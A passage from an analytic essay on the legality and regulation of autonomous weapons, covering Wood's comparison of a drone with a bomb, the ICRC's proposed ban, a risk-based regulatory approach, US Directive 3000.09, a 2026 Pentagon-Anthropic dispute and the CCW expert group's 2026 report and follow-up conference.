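- A small armed drone would shoot the people it identifies as combatants. It recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less reliably. The attacker expects it to kill every soldier and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles.

Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone is too. Since a commander must minimise civilian deaths, choosing the bomb over the drone would be illegal.

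Wood simply assumes the drone's errors, which is an obvious weakness, but the conclusion in this example barely depends on them. Suppose there are eight civilians inside and 36 next door, the drone has enough ammunition, and the bomb leaves the office undamaged. In the table, "half" means the drone shoots half of the civilians it meets, as Wood estimates.

| Weapon and behaviour | Civilians killed in the command post | Civilians killed in the office | Total |
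|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Drone shoots half and stays inside | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Drone shoots everyone and stays inside | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Drone shoots half and also enters the office | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Drone shoots everyone and also enters the office | 8 | 36 | 44 |

Even if the drone mistook every civilian for a soldier, it would kill no more civilians than the bomb, provided it stayed in the building. If it got into the office, it would exceed the limit of 20 deaths even at its usual error rate. With a 22 per cent chance of entering the office, it would kill about as many civilians on average as the bomb (4 + 0.22 × 18 ≈ 8). The commander therefore needs to know more about how reliably the drone stays in the building than about what makes it misidentify people, such as mops. Wood specifies that the drone is tightly limited to the building, and he warns that a weapon without limits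 of time and place could endanger large areas.

The argument is therefore stronger than it first looks, but it applies to fewer cases. The drone's mistakes can harm only people inside the building, and the only alternative considered is a bomb that would harm all of them. A munition that searches 50 kilometres of road for lorries has no such limit, and the alternative may be to wait for a reconnaissance drone to look more closely. Even at the command post, the attacker could perhaps wait until evening, when the secretaries have gone home.

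If the drone shoots about half of the civilians it meets, testers could measure that rate to within about 10 percentage points in only 100 realistic encounters, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.1). Making the encounters realistic is harder. If the army rehearses in its own offices, the result may not hold in a building where the lights have failed and people are hiding under desks. Testers would also need many more trials to rule out rare failures, such as the drone leaving the building.

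Critics may object that the drone makes a civilian the object of the attack, which the law forbids however few people die. The bomb kills civilians because they are near a military target, but the drone picks out a cleaner and shoots him. In reply, Wood asks who would have committed the breach, and when. Wood argues that the drone cannot break the law because it makes no choices, and that the commander directed it at a command post, knowing that it would kill some civilians, just as with the bomb.

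His answer works if the whole operation counts as one attack on one building. If each shooting is a separate attack, nobody has checked any of the targets. Treating the operation as a single attack is natural when a drone clears a building in a few minutes, but much less natural when a weapon searches a city for targets for hours. The Protocol forbids bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. Lawyers who accept Wood's reasoning about the command post still have to decide how large an area and how long a period a single attack can cover.

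### The comparison with human soldiers

A weapon that makes mistakes may still make fewer than a soldier would. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an imagined soldier who sees the battlefield accurately, reasons calmly and does what he intends. Heller cites decades of psychological research showing that real people misperceive, rely on biased shortcuts, and act out of fear and anger, especially in combat. Wood draws on Heller to argue that an autonomous weapon needs only to recognise uniforms about as well as a human combatant could in a similar situation.

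The crew of the Vincennes reported that a climbing airliner was descending. Their mistake is good evidence for Heller's strong argument that a human decision isn't accurate or humane simply because a human made it. But Heller compares how often people and machines make mistakes, and a commander also needs to know when the mistakes will happen.

A machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers in a trial may make more in a war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly fire on 2 cars in every 1,000 in any conditions. A machine wrongly fires on 1 in 1,000 in the conditions its testers used, and on 11 in 1,000 in unfamiliar conditions. The machine is safer only if fewer than 10 per cent of the cars arrive in unfamiliar conditions (1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2).

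Commanders also know from long experience that tired or frightened soldiers shoot too early, so they rotate units and tighten the rules for opening fire. A soldier who has just shot at a harmless car can explain why, and the others at the checkpoint may hesitate next time, whereas identical copies of a program would repeat the mistake. But critics can't reject a machine merely for being opaque, since people are opaque too and often explain their own actions wrongly.

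### The ICRC's case for a ban

The ICRC accepts the legal duties that Wood describes but concludes from them that some weapons are unacceptable in any mission. To spare civilians, a commander has to foresee and limit a weapon's effects. The commander can't do this in any mission if nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain those effects, so the ICRC wants states to ban such weapons outright. Explanation matters as well as prediction because people who don't know why a weapon made a mistake can't tell where it will make the next one.

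The ICRC has also proposed rules for weapons that are fairly predictable. Its *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026), written for the expert group's last session, recommends a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targeting "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a house becomes a military objective only when soldiers use it and stops being one when they leave. This difference matters for predictability because a sensor can often recognise a tank from its shape but can't tell from a house's roof who is inside.

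In practice, the ban on unpredictable weapons may differ from Wood's standard less than it seems. "Sufficiently" in the ICRC's proposal means much the same as "enough" in his. Under Wood's standard, too, a weapon would have no lawful mission if no commander could ever make a defensible estimate of what it would do. But a ban would require governments to decide whether a weapon is predictable enough before they buy it, whereas Wood leaves that decision to a commander in wartime, who may know little about what the testers found. The experience of the Patriot crews in 2003 is a reason to decide early, since nobody had prepared them for misclassifications that had shown up in tests. However, a ban might exclude a weapon that would be safe in an empty stretch of sea.

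### Blanchard and colleagues on degrees of risk

The ban is also difficult to draft. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues object in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that predictability is a matter of degree. The range runs from simple mechanical systems to systems that no armed force would or should use. Nearly all real weapons lie between these extremes, and no obvious line separates the predictable from the unpredictable.

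Mathematics doesn't establish how predictable a weapon must be either. Blanchard and colleagues note that mathematicians have proved limits on predicting the results of artificial systems since the 1950s. The best-known proofs show that no single method can determine how every possible program will behave, but engineers can still verify many particular programs. Hardware also limits what a machine can do, so an unpredictable drone with two bullets can fire at most twice.

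Blanchard and colleagues propose treating unpredictability as one part of a weapon's overall risk. They adapt a method of dividing risk into four parts from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The table applies the four parts to an imaginary munition that uses machine learning to find tanks, in two different places.

| Part of the risk | Meaning | Over a deserted front line | Over a busy road |
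|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What could cause harm | Wrong recognition, a large warhead, hours of searching | The same |
| Exposure | Who and what is within reach | Mostly enemy soldiers | Hundreds of civilian drivers |
| Vulnerability | How easily they come to harm | Soldiers have trenches and expect attack | Drivers have no warning and no shelter |
| Response | What reduces the harm | A boundary and a timer work well | The boundary contains the traffic |

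The parts can make each other worse. Blanchard and colleagues call an effect "cascading" when one problem sets off others. For example, a lost radio link could stop an operator from seeing a weapon's mistake, and the weapon could make another as a result. Regulators would estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, then consider how good their evidence is and how much risk the affected community will accept. They could then ban the weapon, allow it, or allow it under conditions. They might allow a very unpredictable weapon if it could do almost no damage.

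This is a sensible way to compare weapons, and the table shows why one munition may deserve different treatment in different places. The original difficulty remains, because someone has to estimate how likely a weapon is to fail before placing it on the scale, and that estimate will be worst for errors that testers have not found. Using the method does at least require regulators to consider how much they know. Blanchard and colleagues also count certification among the measures that reduce risk, but its value depends on the quality of the tests.

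Deciding how much risk is acceptable may be harder still. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of many interested groups to decide, but acknowledge that it is difficult to define a global community for this purpose. An army gains from a risky weapon, while much of the risk falls on the drivers on the road, who are unlikely to be represented in the forum.

### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

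The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the source of the widely used select-and-engage definition. Sari (2026), a working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, still cites the version of 25 January 2023. The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment before launch. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

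The directive requires developers to show through realistic tests that a weapon works predictably against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Testers must check that the safety features still work after software changes. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt from this approval, so the Pentagon treats the older defensive systems as less worrying.

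These requirements are demanding as written, and they address part of Wallach's complaint about software updates. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, the Pentagon judges its own compliance, and a senior official can waive the approval process when there is an urgent military need. Outsiders also can't tell from the text how good the tests are.

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a public dispute over the reliability of AI models. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence but that today's leading models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's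 offer to help with research on reliability.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, replied that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued.

The argument was about whether a supplier or the government should decide how to use the models, and Parnell did not claim in reply that they were reliable enough. Amodei's statement deserves some weight because companies seldom lose government business by calling their own product unreliable, though a reputation for caution also has commercial value. But he gave no error rates, and he was describing the general-purpose models of early 2026. His statement is therefore weak evidence about later models, and weaker evidence about the small recognition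 programs in missiles and drones.

### What other governments say

American diplomats hold that existing law is enough if properly applied. In a 2025 exchange described in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the United States argued that humanitarian law doesn't itself require human control. Britain agreed, but replied that people can't comply with the law unless they can make informed judgements about a weapon and control its effects. In the American view, which is close to Wood's, control is one way of complying, and a weapon that nobody can call back may be lawful if the commander foresaw its effects well enough.

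Russia goes further in opposing new rules. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He expected autonomous weapons to bring large humanitarian advantages. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. A state could then describe almost any arrangement as human control, including launching a weapon and waiting for it to find something to attack.

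China has described a category of weapons that it considers unacceptable. In a working paper of 2022, it listed five characteristics:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No person intervenes or controls it at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

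The last of these is an explicit rule about predictability, and Lundgren and Wood would also ban self-modifying weapons. But if a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, almost no weapons would qualify, since few armies would want one that attacks whatever it meets. The original Harpy can't be called back, but it attacks only radars and learns nothing, so it would not count as unacceptable. It also doesn't meet China's description of an acceptable weapon, which people must be able to suspend at any time. China's paper leaves such weapons unclassified, although they are among the weapons other governments argue about most.

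At the September meeting, China supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate that everyone could accept. India wanted to avoid stigmatising new technology and asked for more time to deliberate, while Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

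### The expert group's report of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report by consensus after three years of talks. The report sets out elements of a possible agreement but leaves open whether the agreement would be binding.

Paragraph 25 describes lethal autonomous weapons as weapons and other components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and killing someone, without intervention by their operator. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, quotes the paragraph in full. The group's provisional wording of November 2024, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), had covered systems that "identify and/or select" targets. Under the new wording, a Ukrainian drone that only follows a target its operator has locked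 onto probably doesn't count, because the operator selects the target.

The word "capable" brings in many older weapons. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record on the day of adoption that a weapon's purpose and primary function don't matter. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on them. Phalanx, designed to shoot down missiles, can also kill people without anyone's approval, so it appears to be covered. So does a loitering munition with an autonomous mode, even if its crew never uses that mode.

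The chair also explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people give it only a category of target, such as tanks, and it selects which ones to attack. The text treats "a specific group of targets" differently, and by this he meant something like a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves. Scharre draws a similar line when he classes a munition as semi-autonomous if the pilot has seen the column of tanks below. The paragraph therefore gives some support to both sides of the argument about novelty, because it accepts that autonomous weapons already exist but singles out those that choose targets nobody has identified.

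Sari warns in EJIL: Talk! that the wording may cover too much. He describes a network in which the sensors and computers that find, check and attack a target change from one moment to the next, so nobody can always say in advance what belongs to the weapon. Reviewers might have to examine equipment that is not a weapon, simply because it could feed data to one. The changes also make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict, because testers may never have tried that particular combination of equipment.

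The report is much less explicit about predictability than some states wanted. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability (the ability to reconstruct afterwards why a system acted as it did). Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The group campaigns for a ban, but the Austrian government also complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

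The idea remains in different words. In his summary to the United Nations meeting, in den Bosch said the report's safety measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and "anticipated effects" in different circumstances. He also described a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, had argued in March that adequately understanding a weapon's effects depends on its predictability and reliability. If so, a state that accepts the requirement has accepted much of what the deleted words meant, though less explicitly.

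An earlier draft was more specific. The expert group's text of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also called for several practical measures:

- limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
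- human involvement in any significant change to the mission, including changes that result from learning in the field
- a legal review after modifications that significantly affect how the weapon identifies and attacks targets.

This draft shows what the group had provisionally accepted nine months earlier, and states changed parts of it before September. At the United Nations meeting, France said several subjects needed more work, including reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon changing its own mission, and the details of testing. The United States said the group had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. These gaps matter most for machine-learning software, whose errors can change with each retraining.

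States also disagree about what they have accepted. Before the adoption, Turkey told the United Nations session that the text creates no new legal duties and that "must" in several paragraphs only restates the obligations each state already has. It added that the references to control and human judgement don't require constant direct control of a weapon.

Diplomats negotiated this wording, so it is evidence of what their governments will accept, not of how any weapon behaves. Deleting "predictability" from a report didn't make any drone less predictable, and promising to understand a weapon's effects doesn't give anyone that understanding. The text doesn't show what most governments believe either, because the CCW works by consensus and one state's objection can remove a word that 127 other states want to keep.

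### The October vote and the November conference

The UN General Assembly, by contrast, decides by vote. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, approved a non-binding resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. According to the ICRC, as quoted by Anews, 163 states backed the call, or about 84 per cent of the UN's 193 members.

Support for a binding treaty was narrower. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, or about 55 per cent. By November, around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed treaty negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel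 opposed the plan, and any one of them could have blocked it under the consensus rule.

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November. It gave the expert group two years to draft an instrument and recommend its legal force. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, a Turkish newspaper report, says that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

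Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible and called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and again asked states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

The group can now recommend a new protocol to the CCW, a political declaration or something in between. A protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it. The drafters must also return to the questions they left open in September, including whether a weapon that has passed legal review needs another review each time engineers retrain its software.
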